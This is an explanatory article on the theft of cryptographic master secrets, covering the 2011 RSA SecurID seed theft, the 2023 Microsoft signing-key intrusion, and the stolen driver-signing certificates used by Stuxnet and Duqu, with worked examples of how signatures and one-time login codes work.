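# Theft of cryptographic keys and master secrets from major technology firms

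## What a master secret is and what its thief can do

A master secret is a single cryptographic key, or a small store of keys, whose holder can impersonate many customers at once or decrypt what they send. Firms that vouch for people and machines hold such secrets: makers of login devices and SIM cards, software publishers, and the cloud companies that run other organisations' email. A key that opens millions of accounts may be only a few hundred bytes long, and the keys for a whole product line may fit on a memory stick.

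Since about 2010 intruders have repeatedly taken or misused such secrets, and some of them almost certainly worked for states. In 2011 someone stole the numbers used to generate login codes on SecurID fobs, small devices that the American security firm RSA sold to companies and governments. In 2023 a group with links to China used a Microsoft key to read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts, investigated the 2023 intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) compares a cloud provider's signing keys to crown jewels.

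### Shared secrets and key pairs

A shared secret is a number that both sides of a conversation hold. The SIM card in a phone contains one, called a key, and the mobile operator keeps a copy in a database. When the phone joins the network, the operator sends it a random challenge. The SIM combines the challenge with its key and returns the result. The operator does the same calculation and lets the phone connect if the results match. The key itself never travels over the air. A SecurID fob similarly computes its codes from the time and a secret number stored inside it, called the seed.

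Under this arrangement, a computer checks a phone or fob using the same secret number the device uses to answer. Anyone who can check a device can therefore imitate it, and a thief can steal the number from any computer that does the checking. There is often a third copy, because whoever put the number into the device may have kept a record. If the manufacturer kept one, a thief can steal the keys to millions of devices from that one company without going near a phone or fob.

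A key pair avoids this. It consists of two mathematically related numbers, a private half that the owner keeps and a public half that anyone may have. The private half, or signing key, makes digital signatures, and the public half checks them. (Key pairs are also used for encryption, but most of these thefts concern signing.) Because the public half cannot make signatures, a company can publish it and keep the signing key in only one place. But because anyone can check a signature, it is also very convenient, and therefore tempting, for the company to use one key to vouch for everybody.

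The two kinds of secret also differ in what a thief must do to use them. A thief with the key from a SIM only has to listen. On the mobile networks of the early 2010s, he could even decrypt calls he had recorded before he got the key, and neither the phone nor the operator would detect it. A signing key can't decrypt anything, so its thief has to present a forged login or malware to a computer that trusts the signature, and that computer may keep a log.

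### A signature worked by hand

The best-known scheme for key pairs is RSA, named after the same three inventors as the company. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but the arithmetic also works with small numbers. For example, a key pair could have a public modulus of 33 and a public exponent of 3, which everyone knows, and a private exponent of 7, which only the owner knows.

To sign the message 5, the owner raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 5⁷ is 78,125, and 78,125 is 33 × 2,367 + 14, the signature is 14. Anyone who receives the 5 and the 14 can check them with the public numbers alone. 14³ is 2,744, which is 33 × 83 + 5, so the remainder is 5, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to 6 on the way, the check would still give 5, which would not match.

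Suppose a thief learns the 7. If he signs the message 5, he gets 14, the same number the owner got. He can also sign a 6, which the owner never wrote. His signature is 6⁷ mod 33, which is 30, and it passes the check because 30³ mod 33 is 6. Nothing in the number 30 shows who computed it. Real schemes sign a short fingerprint of the message instead of the message itself, and some mix in random numbers so that two signatures on the same text differ, but neither step helps distinguish the owner from the thief. The phrase "forged signature" is therefore slightly misleading, because the signature is valid even though the wrong person made it. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020), an entry in the American non-profit's public catalogue of hackers' techniques, also distinguishes stolen signing material, which gives valid signatures, from cruder tricks that use invalid ones.

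Without the key, even an expert who fully understands the method cannot forge a login. After the 2023 intrusion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to re-enact what the intruders had done. According to the Review Board, it could imitate the way they extracted email but could not reproduce the forged login, because it did not have the stolen key.

The other way to get the 7 is to calculate it. The modulus 33 is 3 × 11, and subtracting one from each factor and multiplying the results gives 20. The private exponent is 7 because 7 times 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Anyone who can factor the modulus can therefore work out the key. Factoring 33 takes a moment, but real moduli commonly have 617 digits, and no published method can factor one of those on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

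This assumption became less safe in December 2026, when US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). OpenAI and Anthropic then said jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), so outsiders cannot tell which keys are at risk. The companies and both governments see no immediate threat to the public. The US guidance even suggests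 3,072-bit RSA, whose modulus has about 925 digits, as a stopgap.

No public evidence suggests that anyone calculated a key in the thefts of 2011 to 2023. Microsoft's investigators did consider the possibility in 2023, when one of their 46 hypotheses was that an adversary had a quantum computer able to break public-key cryptography.

### Certificates, access tokens and the life of a key

A public key is only a number, so a customer needs some reason to believe that it belongs to the bank. A certificate provides one because it is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named company or website. The signer is a certificate authority, a firm whose signed certificates browsers and operating systems trust. When a customer opens the bank's website, the browser follows a chain of signatures. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) describes how the browser checks the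 site's certificate against the authority's intermediate certificate, and the intermediate against a root certificate that ships with the browser. A thief who can sign as the authority can therefore make his own key pair and certify it in the bank's name, without needing the bank's own key.

Code signing applies the same idea to software. The publisher's name that appears when someone installs a program comes from a certificate, and the signature shows that nobody has altered the program since the publisher signed it. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* notes that people and security tools may trust signed code more than unsigned code even when they don't know who wrote it. Almost any software company's signing key is therefore useful to a thief.

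An access token is a digitally signed message that identifies a user to an online service and specifies what they may open. When someone signs in to webmail, the login system checks their password and gives the browser a token. The mail service then checks only the token's signature, so the user can read messages all day without retyping the password. Anyone with the signing key can create such tokens for any user. The thief doesn't need the user's password or a code from a phone or fob, because only the login system checks those, and a forged token bypasses it.

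A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that uses a key internally and is designed not to release it. Banks use HSMs to check the PINs that customers type at cash machines. An intruder in a bank's network may be able to send requests to the module, but he cannot take the key, so he can no longer use it once the bank removes him from the network.

Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule and ceasing to trust the old one, much as an office changes its door code every month. Issuing a new key doesn't stop a thief if systems still accept the stolen one. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "cryptoperiod" for a key's permitted lifetime and lists the consequences of exposure among the factors that should set it. The signing key in the 2023 intrusion served Microsoft's consumer accounts and dated from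 2016. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021.

An owner who cannot wait for a key or certificate to reach its normal end can revoke it, declaring it invalid early, as a bank cancels a lost card. Revocation works only where somebody checks whether the key or certificate is still valid. Withdrawing trust on a large scale is slow even when there has been no theft. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave certificate authorities and websites until 15 March 2027, a little over three months, to stop relying on authorities' P-256 keys, a common type. Hurst counted about one in four unexpired web certificates under such keys.

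A key's scope is the set of accounts, systems or devices that it can open or authenticate. Scope depends as much on how systems check the key as on what its maker intended. Microsoft issued the 2016 key for consumer accounts only, but a flaw in how its business email service checked signatures let the key open essentially any mailbox on that service.

### What to ask of each theft

The first question is what the secret could open, because the owner may be wrong about this, as Microsoft was. The next is where it was kept and how it got out. NIST used to compare a key to the combination of a safe, in a passage that *NIST Releases SP 800-57, Part 1, Rev. 3* reproduces. The comparison also fits theft, because a burglar who copies a combination leaves the owner still in possession of it. An investigator therefore has to find traces of copying, and there may be none if the company didn't keep the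 right logs. When the Review Board finished its work, Microsoft still did not know how or when the 2016 key had got out. The Board considered a loss by unknown means far more serious than an ordinary one, since the company cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed it.

The damage also depends on who notices the theft and when. A firm that detects the copying can replace the secret before anyone uses it, but it is too late to prevent all the damage if a customer first detects the secret being used, as the US State Department did in 2023.

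How quickly the owner can make a stolen secret worthless depends a good deal on the product's physical form. Microsoft could stop trusting a key on its own servers, but the makers of fobs and SIM cards have put their secrets into objects that customers carry, and mailing out replacements takes months. The cost of replacement is usually the easiest part of the damage to establish. The public may never learn what the thief read or what his government did with it.

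### Why states want master secrets

The main attraction of stealing a master secret is that one theft replaces many break-ins. An intelligence service that wants the mail of five hundred people can try to trick each of them into giving up a password, but some will not fall for it. With the right signing key, it needs nothing from any of them. Microsoft saw the 2023 intruders turn to phishing, or sending deceptive messages, almost as soon as it cut off their stolen key, as they tried to get back into the mailboxes they had lost.

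Use of the key also looks like normal access. The service verifies the signature and opens the mailbox, as it would for any legitimate user. The State Department had built an alarm for unusual mailbox access, but even when it went off, the activity could have been innocent, and the alarm had been false before.

A master secret is a single point of failure for the thief too. One discovery can end his access to every target at once, so he has reason to use it sparingly. Microsoft believes the 2023 group did this. The group could have opened nearly any mailbox on the service, but it chose 22 organisations and about 500 related personal accounts. An espionage service can be this patient more easily than a criminal gang, whose profit tends to come from volume. Criminals do steal signing material, however. MITRE lists Scattered Spider, a criminal group, as a user of certificates stolen from the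 chipmaker NVIDIA.

### Who was behind the cases

The evidence of state involvement varies by case. It is most direct for the operation against Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, because it comes from the British and American agencies' own documents, which Edward Snowden leaked. The dispute in that case is over how many keys the agencies obtained. In the theft of the Microsoft key, the Review Board described the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, as affiliated with China. Microsoft calls the group China-based, and the FBI and CISA judged the campaign consistent with a sophisticated state actor.

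The evidence about who was responsible is more mixed in cases involving stolen code-signing keys. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, carried a driver with a valid signature from the Taiwanese chip firm Realtek. MITRE's entry on Stuxnet records the signature but names no state. Press investigations have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it. There is less public evidence about who was behind the intrusions at the software firms Adobe and Bit9. The main clue to who attacked DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, is that the victims were mostly internet users in Iran.

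After the 2023 intrusion, Google's threat analysts linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind the 2011 theft of RSA's SecurID seeds and Operation Aurora, a series of break-ins at Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that the same people have been doing this kind of work for at least 15 years. That may well be true, but the Review Board published little of the evidence for the connection, and one shared entity is weak evidence that the same people were active throughout.

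## The theft of RSA's SecurID seeds in 2011

In 2011 RSA belonged to EMC, an American data-storage company. Sam Curry, then RSA's chief technology officer, recalled on the podcast Malicious Life that SecurID fobs brought in a little over half of RSA's business. Customers had about 40 million fobs in use, according to Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011). An employee working remotely typically logged in with a user name, a PIN and the six digits shown on the fob, so a thief who had learned the PIN still could not get in without the fob.

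### How a fob and a server arrive at the same code

A SecurID fob has no connection to any network. It contains a battery, a clock, a small screen and its seed, a 128-bit number that RSA wrote into it during manufacture. About once a minute, the fob runs the seed and the time through an encryption function, shortens the result to six digits and displays them. The customer's login server has a copy of the seed, filed under the fob's serial number, and a record of which employee carries that fob. When the employee types in a code, the server runs the same calculation and compares the results. The fob's clock can drift, so a server will often also accept the code for the minute before or after.

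Nobody can work out a fob's seed from its codes. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds and only a million possible codes, so each code matches about 3.4 × 10³² seeds. Seven codes from the same fob would in principle be enough to identify the seed, but a thief would have to try the possible seeds one after another, and no computer could get through them.

An attacker can skip that search by stealing a list of the seeds RSA actually used. Each customer's server needs the seeds of the fobs it has to check, and RSA supplied them. RSA also kept copies, probably so it could help customers who lost their seed files, since their fobs would be useless without them. At 16 bytes each, the seeds of all 40 million fobs come to 640 megabytes, which would fit on a CD.

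### What the seeds were worth to a thief

This arithmetic is the author's own and assumes that codes are spread evenly over the million possible values, as a good encryption function should ensure.

A thief without the seeds has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a code, or three in a million if the server also accepts the codes for the minutes just before and after. Servers usually lock an account after a few wrong codes, so guessing almost never works.

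An attacker with all 40 million seeds could almost always identify an employee's fob from two of her login codes. If he tricked her into logging in on a fake page, he would see her code but not know which fob produced it. He could then compute what every fob would have shown at that minute, which takes an ordinary computer seconds, and keep the ones that match. With a million possible codes, about 40 fobs would match. If he caught a second login, each wrong candidate would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching again, so the chance that any of them remained would be about 40 in a million, or one in 25,000.

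An attacker who also knows which seeds went to which customer can usually identify a fob from a single code. If the customer has 45,000 fobs, a code will match 0.045 wrong seeds on average, so it identifies the right fob about 96% of the time.

The seeds don't contain user names or PINs, so a thief still needs both, but he can capture them when an employee types them into a fake login page. The code captured with them expires within a minute or two. With the seed, the thief can compute future codes himself. Stealing the seeds therefore opened no account directly, but it removed the protection that the fob had added and left the login only as safe as its PIN.

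### The break-in

On 3 March 2011 someone sent an email with the subject "2011 Recruitment plan" to an EMC employee and copied in three others. The sender disguised it as a message from a recruiting website and included one line asking the reader to open the attached spreadsheet. The spreadsheet contained an Adobe Flash object, which Excel ran automatically. The object exploited a flaw that Adobe had not yet fixed and installed Poison Ivy, a program for controlling a computer remotely. The antivirus firm F-Secure found the email five months later among tens of millions of malware samples. Somebody, probably at EMC or RSA, had uploaded it to a public virus-scanning site in March, and nobody had noticed.

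RSA published its account on 1 April in a blog post by Uri Rivner, its head of new technologies. He wrote that the phishing email went to two groups of employees, none of them especially senior. iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA* reported that the email landed in the junk folder, but one employee was intrigued enough to retrieve it. According to Wanner's summary in *RSA/EMC* (2011), the attackers had most likely picked their targets from social networking sites.

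The Japanese blogger ukky3 (2011), in *RSAへの攻撃の手口 (APT)*, described the later steps in Rivner's account. The intruders monitored network traffic from the first computer, collected the passwords of more senior staff, and used them to enter the servers they were after. They put what they found in password-protected archives and began sending them to a machine outside the company.

Ten years later, in Malicious Life's *RSA Breach*, Curry gave a different account of how the attack began. He said the attackers had first broken into a human-resources partner with weaker security and exploited its practice of exchanging recruitment spreadsheets with RSA. The email that F-Secure recovered had a forged sender, which the attackers could have done without breaking into a partner, though knowing about the spreadsheets would have helped. Curry also remembers a late-night call about an incident during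 RSA's annual conference in mid-February, more than two weeks before the email. He and his colleagues thought they had contained the incident. It may have been unrelated, or the intruders may have been active for longer than RSA's blog post suggests.

The theft ended when an RSA employee noticed outgoing data that looked wrong for the connection it was using and shut down the production systems during the transfer. The podcast's narrator dates this to Monday 14 March. Dave Castignola, then a vice-president, remembers servers going offline and a missed software delivery before the preceding weekend, so the shutdown may have come a few days earlier. RSA had a tool that should have stopped encrypted data from leaving, but Castignola says the intruders had corrupted it.

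Staff examined the outgoing data and found an encrypted container that held secret SecurID material. RSA had the key and could open it, but the intruders could read it only if they had stolen the key too, and the company had no evidence either way. The key was in effect a second master secret, much smaller than the seeds it protected. Without it, even the complete file would have been worthless. By Curry's account, the intruders had only about half of the file when the transfer was interrupted. With the key, that half would still let them imitate half of the fobs.

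### Disclosure within a day

The executives took nearly three days to be sure that SecurID material had been stolen. They met on the morning of Wednesday 16 March. According to Curry, someone at the meeting pointed out that no law, rule or contract required them to say anything. Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, swore and said that they would do the right thing. Curry says that the decision to go public took five minutes and that the announcement followed 21 hours later, on the afternoon of 17 March. The podcast's narrator puts the gap at about 30 hours. Either would be fast for a corporate breach, and the announcement came only two weeks after the email.

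RSA could move quickly because it had detected the theft itself. Coviello (2011), in *Written Testimony*, told a US House committee that this was unusual, citing a Verizon study in which outsiders had alerted the victim in 86% of breaches. According to Curry, 1,200 of RSA's 2,400 employees had set aside their normal work within a week to help with the response.

But the announcement told customers little. EMC (2011) filed Coviello's open letter with the US securities regulator on the day it appeared. Coviello wrote that intruders had extracted "certain information", some of it related to SecurID, but he did not mention seeds. He said he was confident that the information did not allow a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, though it might make the fobs less effective "as part of a broader attack".

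A separate note to customers urged immediate action and made nine general recommendations, including enforcing strong PINs, warning staff about suspicious emails and checking whether help desks were leaking information. Replacing the fobs was not among them. The advice makes most sense if the seeds had been stolen, since a thief who had them would next need PINs and user names, which phishing emails and careless help desks could provide. Some outsiders drew that conclusion within days. Rich (2011), in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information*, compared RSA's support notes to a description of an elephant, including its trunk, from someone who won't confirm that it is an elephant.

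RSA's list of frequently asked questions included whether the customer's own SecurID records had been among the stolen data. Carr (2011) pointed out in *Breach of Trust* that RSA answered neither yes nor no, and repeated that an attacker would also need information that only the customer held. Carr concluded that the thieves had taken everything RSA had, but RSA's answer doesn't show this, because an attacker with a tenth of the seeds would need the same extra information. The answer would have been true whether the loss was small or total, so customers could not use it to decide whether to buy new fobs.

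Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, criticised the secrecy in *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011). He wrote that many companies and government agencies had long relied on SecurID, and that the incident showed the danger of firms like RSA not being open. The secrecy could be defended on the grounds that, if the intruders had the container but not its key, an exact description of the loss would have told them what to come back for. But RSA didn't make this argument in its public letters, and it could have briefed customers privately. It did hold hundreds of private conversations, some under confidentiality agreements, though Curry and Castignola don't say whether it told those customers about the seeds.

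Coviello wrote a second open letter on 6 June, which Finextra printed in full. Four days earlier, RSA had confirmed that someone had used the information taken in March in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the largest American defence contractor. He offered replacement fobs to customers whose users were concentrated in one organisation and who mainly wanted to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. Firms with many consumers, such as banks, would get help with software that looks for suspicious logins. In an interview reported in Fox News' *SecurIDs Come Under Siege*, he said the offer of monitoring and new fobs extended to "virtually every customer we have".

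Coviello did not withdraw the March assurance. He called the attempt on Lockheed a "broader attack", the phrase he had used in March for the risk that remained, and said it revealed no new weakness in SecurID. He was right in a narrow sense, because an attacker with only the seeds cannot log in, so an attack that uses them is never "direct". But a customer who read the March letter quickly would have thought that the fobs still worked. The June letter also shows that RSA had already sped up the replacement of fobs for defence companies, because it suspected that the thieves wanted military secrets, while other customers had been getting advice about PINs and phishing.

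### Lockheed Martin and the other contractors

The attack on Lockheed came in late May. Lockheed said that its security staff had detected and stopped it, and that no customer, programme or employee data had been compromised. The company was already sending out 45,000 new fobs, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. It also reset every user's password and added another step to its remote login.

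SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reported that some security experts doubted Lockheed was disclosing the full extent of the intrusion. F-Secure wrote that the hackers had used the SecurID information to break in successfully, but it called this part of the "current theory" and gave no evidence from Lockheed's network. No public evidence contradicts Lockheed's statement that nothing was lost, but the company had an interest in saying so, and outsiders had no way to check.

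The evidence for other victims is thinner. An internal email at L-3 Communications, another defence contractor, reportedly described an attack involving duplicate SecurID fobs. Carr criticised RSA for never mentioning it. Northrop Grumman suspended all remote access to its network around the same time, which led to rumours of a similar attack. It could have done so because it had found an intruder, or only because it had heard about Lockheed. Neither report established that an attacker had used RSA's seeds.

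Official statements from the following months differ on how many victims there were. In October 2011 Coviello told Congress that RSA knew of only one attack involving the stolen information, and that the target had reported it as unsuccessful. Five months later General Keith Alexander, who led both US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, wrote in *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012) that intruders had exploited what they stole to breach the systems of some users outside the Defense Department soon after the RSA theft. He did not name the victims. The two statements are compatible if the later victims told the government but not RSA, or if Alexander was counting the attack on Lockheed as a breach. Alexander was imprecise on technical points, writing that the intruders had compromised the SecurID algorithm and exploited stolen certificates, although a fob's code depends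 on a seed and involves no certificate.

### Did the thieves ever have the key?

Curry now thinks the stolen seeds were probably useless to the thieves. About five weeks after the first attack, he says, intruders tried again and failed because RSA's network was still shut down. RSA's staff assumed they wanted the other half of the file, but in October 2011 the company found evidence that they had come for the decryption key. Curry reasoned that they would not have come back for a key they already had, and concluded that the March theft was "probably a non-event". The executives decided not to announce this because customers had already replaced what they needed to, and more headlines might have done further harm.

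If he is right, it is hard to see how the same information could have helped anyone attack Lockheed in May. RSA may have been wrong in June to link the theft to that attack. Or the attackers may have used other SecurID information, since RSA never published a list of what it lost. It is also possible that one group had the key and another did not. Curry says RSA found two sets of intruders in its network, a mediocre team of about eight people and a far more skilled one that had hacked the first. One team's failure to fetch the key in April is weak evidence about what the other had.

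The statements from 2011 deserve more weight than Curry's recollection, because RSA confirmed a connection with Lockheed despite having a commercial reason to deny it. Curry has not published the October evidence, and his account favors RSA, whose products he ran. However, RSA never released the evidence for its June confirmation either. The attackers most likely had at least some usable seeds by late May, but nobody outside the investigation can show that the seeds were decisive.

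### What the theft cost

EMC's *Form 10-Q* (2011), a quarterly report to the securities regulator, records a charge of $66.3 million in the second quarter of 2011 for the expanded customer programme, including the replacement of fobs. It also records a reserve of $81.3 million for the same purpose on 30 June. Adding the two would count much of the money twice. The charge is what EMC deducted from its profits in that quarter, while the reserve is what it had set aside for bills still to come.

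The reserve was larger than the charge because EMC had already put money aside in the first quarter, when it began investigating the attack, securing its systems and helping customers. EMC gave no figure for those earlier costs in its note on the charge. If the $66.3 million was the only addition in the second quarter, at least $15 million of the reserve must date from the first, and EMC had booked at least $81.3 million in total costs by the end of June.

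EMC said it had expanded the programme only in June and expected to finish most of it by the end of the year, so much of the $66.3 million charge must have been for work it had not yet done. Computerworld's *EMC expects RSA breach cost US$81.3 million* (2011) instead treated the charge as costs from April to June that left out future spending. EMC's 2012 forecast included the release of excess reserve, worth about $18 million in net income, according to StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012).

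These sums are too small to have paid for replacing every fob. Spread over 40 million fobs, $81.3 million is about two dollars each, and it also had to cover postage and the rest of the programme. EMC probably expected most of the fobs to stay in use until they expired. Many belonged to bank customers, for whom Coviello had proposed monitoring instead of replacement. Alexander said in his statement that the Defense Department had replaced all of its fobs, and he reported no intrusions into its networks connected with the theft.

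Like RSA, the cryptocurrency wallet maker Keystone had built its secret into hardware. An intruder took the key that its devices use to prove they are genuine. In October 2026, Keystone said it would destroy 18,835 unsold devices, whose memory accepts only one such key (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026).

The $66.3 million charge hurt RSA's results for a single quarter. RSA's gross profit fell from 69% of revenue in the second quarter of 2010 to 35% a year later, but would have been about 68% without the charge. The charge was a little over 1% of the $4.8 billion in revenue that EMC as a whole took in that quarter.

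Customers kept buying RSA's products after the theft. RSA's revenue grew 8% in the quarter of the theft, as EMC (2011) reported, and 13% in the next one, from $173.3 million to $196.1 million. It was still growing in the second quarter of 2013, though only by 3%, according to EMC (2013). These figures cover all of RSA's products, so SecurID itself may have done worse. Even so, RSA's overall revenue was far from the collapse that Curry and Castignola had feared in March 2011. One explanation is that switching was expensive, because a customer had to buy another system and give everyone new devices, while RSA was offering to replace the old ones.

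EMC's accounts leave out what customers spent. Lockheed had to replace the fobs of 45,000 people and reset every password, and other companies paid staff to follow RSA's nine recommendations without knowing what they were defending against. Nobody appears to have published a total of these costs.

### The attribution to China

The best-known public attribution dates from 27 March 2012, when Alexander appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee. His written statement discusses RSA twice but does not name a culprit or connect RSA with China. One of the passages comes in a discussion of cybercrime, just before a remark that states were taking advantage of the same trend.

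Alexander came closer to blaming China in his spoken answers. Senator Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, had raised China's industrial espionage and asked for examples of stolen technology. Alexander said that the Chinese were stealing a great deal of military-related equipment. He said he could not go into specifics, but that some "very public" cases gave a good idea of the problem, the most recent being RSA. "If they can do it against RSA", he added, most other companies were vulnerable too. In the transcript published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012), no one says outright during that exchange that China attacked RSA, but it is hard to read the answer any other way.

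Press reports were firmer than the general's own words. Breaking Defense's *China Attacked Internet Security Company RSA* (2012) reported that he had "confirmed" that China was behind the theft, and Dark Reading's *NSA Chief China Behind RSA Attacks* reported that he had told senators China was responsible. Both fairly summarize what he evidently meant, but they treat an example he gave in answer to a question about China as a formal finding. He offered the senators no evidence for it, at least in open session.

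Curry also blames China and gives some of his reasons. RSA's analysts watched the intruders before removing them, and saw that the less skilled team kept office hours, with regular lunch breaks, almost exactly twelve hours out of step with Massachusetts. Those hours match the working day in Beijing, but also in Singapore, Taipei and Perth. He says the second team came from the same country but doesn't explain how RSA knew. F-Secure added that the Poison Ivy program reported to a domain that had long appeared in similar espionage attacks. The evidence makes a Chinese state operation likely. It is much weaker support for the later claim that the same group attacked Google, RSA and Microsoft, since there seem to have been two teams inside RSA's network alone.

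## Stolen code-signing keys, from Stuxnet to Bit9

RSA's seeds were useful only against organisations that had bought SecurID fobs. A key for signing Windows drivers is useful against far more targets, because Windows accepts the signature on any computer, even if the owner has never heard of the company behind it. These keys are also more widely held. Any firm that makes sound chips or network cards may have one, and few of those firms expect to interest a foreign intelligence service.

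### What Windows checks before it loads a driver

A driver is a program that lets the operating system control a piece of hardware. Drivers often run in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows. Malware authors want their code to run there because it can hide files and interfere with other programs, including antivirus software. The main obstacle is that 64-bit editions of Windows have refused to load unsigned kernel drivers since Vista, according to Microsoft's *Driver Signing*. The 32-bit editions don't have this rule.

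Microsoft could not sign every printer and scanner driver itself, so it approved certificate authorities to issue certificates to hardware makers. Gen Digital's *DirtyMoe*, a study by researchers at the antivirus maker Avast, explains that when such a driver loads, the kernel checks that the chain of certificates behind its signature leads back to a root built into Windows. The kernel does this offline because a computer has no network connection when it first starts up, so it does not check whether anyone has revoked the certificate.

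These checks don't cover what the driver does, so a malicious driver with a genuine Realtek signature passes them. The Windows Club adds that hardware makers got their certificates after minimal vetting and had to store the private keys themselves. The security of the Windows kernel therefore depended on how well each company protected its key.

A signature also helps malware outside the kernel, because antivirus programs often skip signed files to save time. For *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitras took five pieces of ransomware that nearly every antivirus product recognised and added signatures copied from other programs. A copied signature doesn't match its new file, so any proper check would reject it, but 34 antivirus products missed at least one of the altered files. A stolen key is more useful to an attacker than a copied signature, because it can produce signatures that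 pass a proper check.

### Stuxnet: Realtek and JMicron

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It searched for machines used to program industrial controllers, and it used two drivers to hide its files and insert its code into other programs. These drivers were unsigned in the earliest known version, from June 2009, but that version still infected computers at four organisations, according to the timeline in Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*. The attackers signed a driver with Realtek's key on 25 January 2010. They evidently could manage without a signature, but according to Symantec they wanted to avoid suspicion.

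Windows gave no warning when the drivers were installed, even though Realtek's certificate had expired in June 2010, according to a US government advisory from CISA. Expiry usually doesn't affect software that is already signed. When publishers sign a program, they can ask an outside service to certify the date, and a signature made while the certificate was valid then stays good indefinitely. These timestamps keep old programs from failing when their makers' certificates expire, and they work equally well for signed malware.

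VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus firm, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. Verisign, the certificate authority, revoked Realtek's certificate on 16 July, almost six months after the attackers had signed the worm's driver. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, had doubted that this would happen. They wrote on Securelist, the company's research site, that recalling the certificate of so large a manufacturer wasn't feasible because it would make an enormous amount of Realtek's software unusable. A post on the Cryptography mailing list suggested that Realtek and Verisign would have had the same worry.

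A day after the revocation, the Slovak antivirus firm ESET identified a new Stuxnet driver signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron, another Taiwanese chip company. *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries* (Bureau, 2010) suggested that the attackers might have switched certificates because the first had been exposed, or might simply use different ones for different attacks. The attackers had compiled the driver on 14 July, so they were not reacting to the revocation. They may have switched because Realtek's certificate had expired, so they could no longer get a valid timestamp for a new signature. Verisign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July, five days after ESET's discovery.

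According to Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, revoking the certificates only prevented the attackers from signing anything new. Stuxnet would still infect computers, and its driver would still load without a warning. Revocation was therefore somewhat useful for JMicron's certificate, which had two years left to run, but of very little use for Realtek's.

Kim and colleagues found that Verisign had in fact backdated the revocation of Realtek's certificate to the day the attackers signed their driver. That invalidated the malicious signature and the signatures on all the harmless programs Realtek had signed with that key after that date. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different checks. A program that looked up revocations would have rejected the driver, but the kernel didn't look them up.

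By September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, some 60% of them in Iran. It thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack before anyone discovered the worm.

### Duqu and Duqu 2.0: C-Media and Foxconn

In October 2011 a laboratory at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics found malware closely related to Stuxnet and named it Duqu. It was built for espionage. *W32.Duqu*, by Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, puts the number of victims at only six to ten organisations. One of Duqu's drivers was signed with a certificate belonging to C-Media, a Taiwanese maker of audio chips. The certificate authority revoked it on 14 October, the same day the laboratory alerted Symantec. That is about as fast as revocation gets, but the first recorded attack dated from early April. The attackers also continued after the revocation, compiling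 a new variant on 17 October and sending out new modules the next day.

Kaspersky found the third member of the family, Duqu 2.0, on its own network in 2015, after an engineer testing a product noticed odd traffic on a server. Most of the malware ran only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it. The attackers had placed a signed driver on internet-facing servers so they could get back in. According to Securelist's *The Duqu 2.0 persistence module*, the driver waited for a secret keyword and then forwarded the sender's traffic into the internal network, disguised as encrypted web browsing.

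The attackers signed this driver on 19 February 2015 with a certificate belonging to Foxconn, which assembles iPhones and other products. Foxconn had used the certificate two years earlier to sign a few drivers for Dell laptops. Costin Raiu, who led Kaspersky's research team, was puzzled that the attackers had used a signed driver, since they also had unpublished exploits that let them load unsigned code into the kernel. Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0* reports that he concluded the signed driver was insurance in case Microsoft fixed those flaws.

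Kaspersky knew about the earlier Taiwanese certificates and searched its systems for unusual signatures. Foxconn's signature was so rare that it stood out at once and led the investigators to the driver. Kaspersky told Verisign and Foxconn about the misuse but did not give a revocation date in its report. The certificate was due to expire in August 2015.

### Who made them, and how the keys left Taiwan

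There is fairly strong evidence that one group, or closely connected groups, made all three programs. Chien and colleagues concluded that whoever wrote Duqu had either written Stuxnet or had its source code, and Kaspersky treats the attackers of 2011 and 2015 as the same people. The evidence about which governments they worked for is weaker. Packet Storm's article repeats the usual attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and adds that many researchers believe Israel created both versions of Duqu alone. The targets are consistent with these attributions, since Duqu 2.0 also infected hotels that hosted the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, but the link to particular governments remains an inference.

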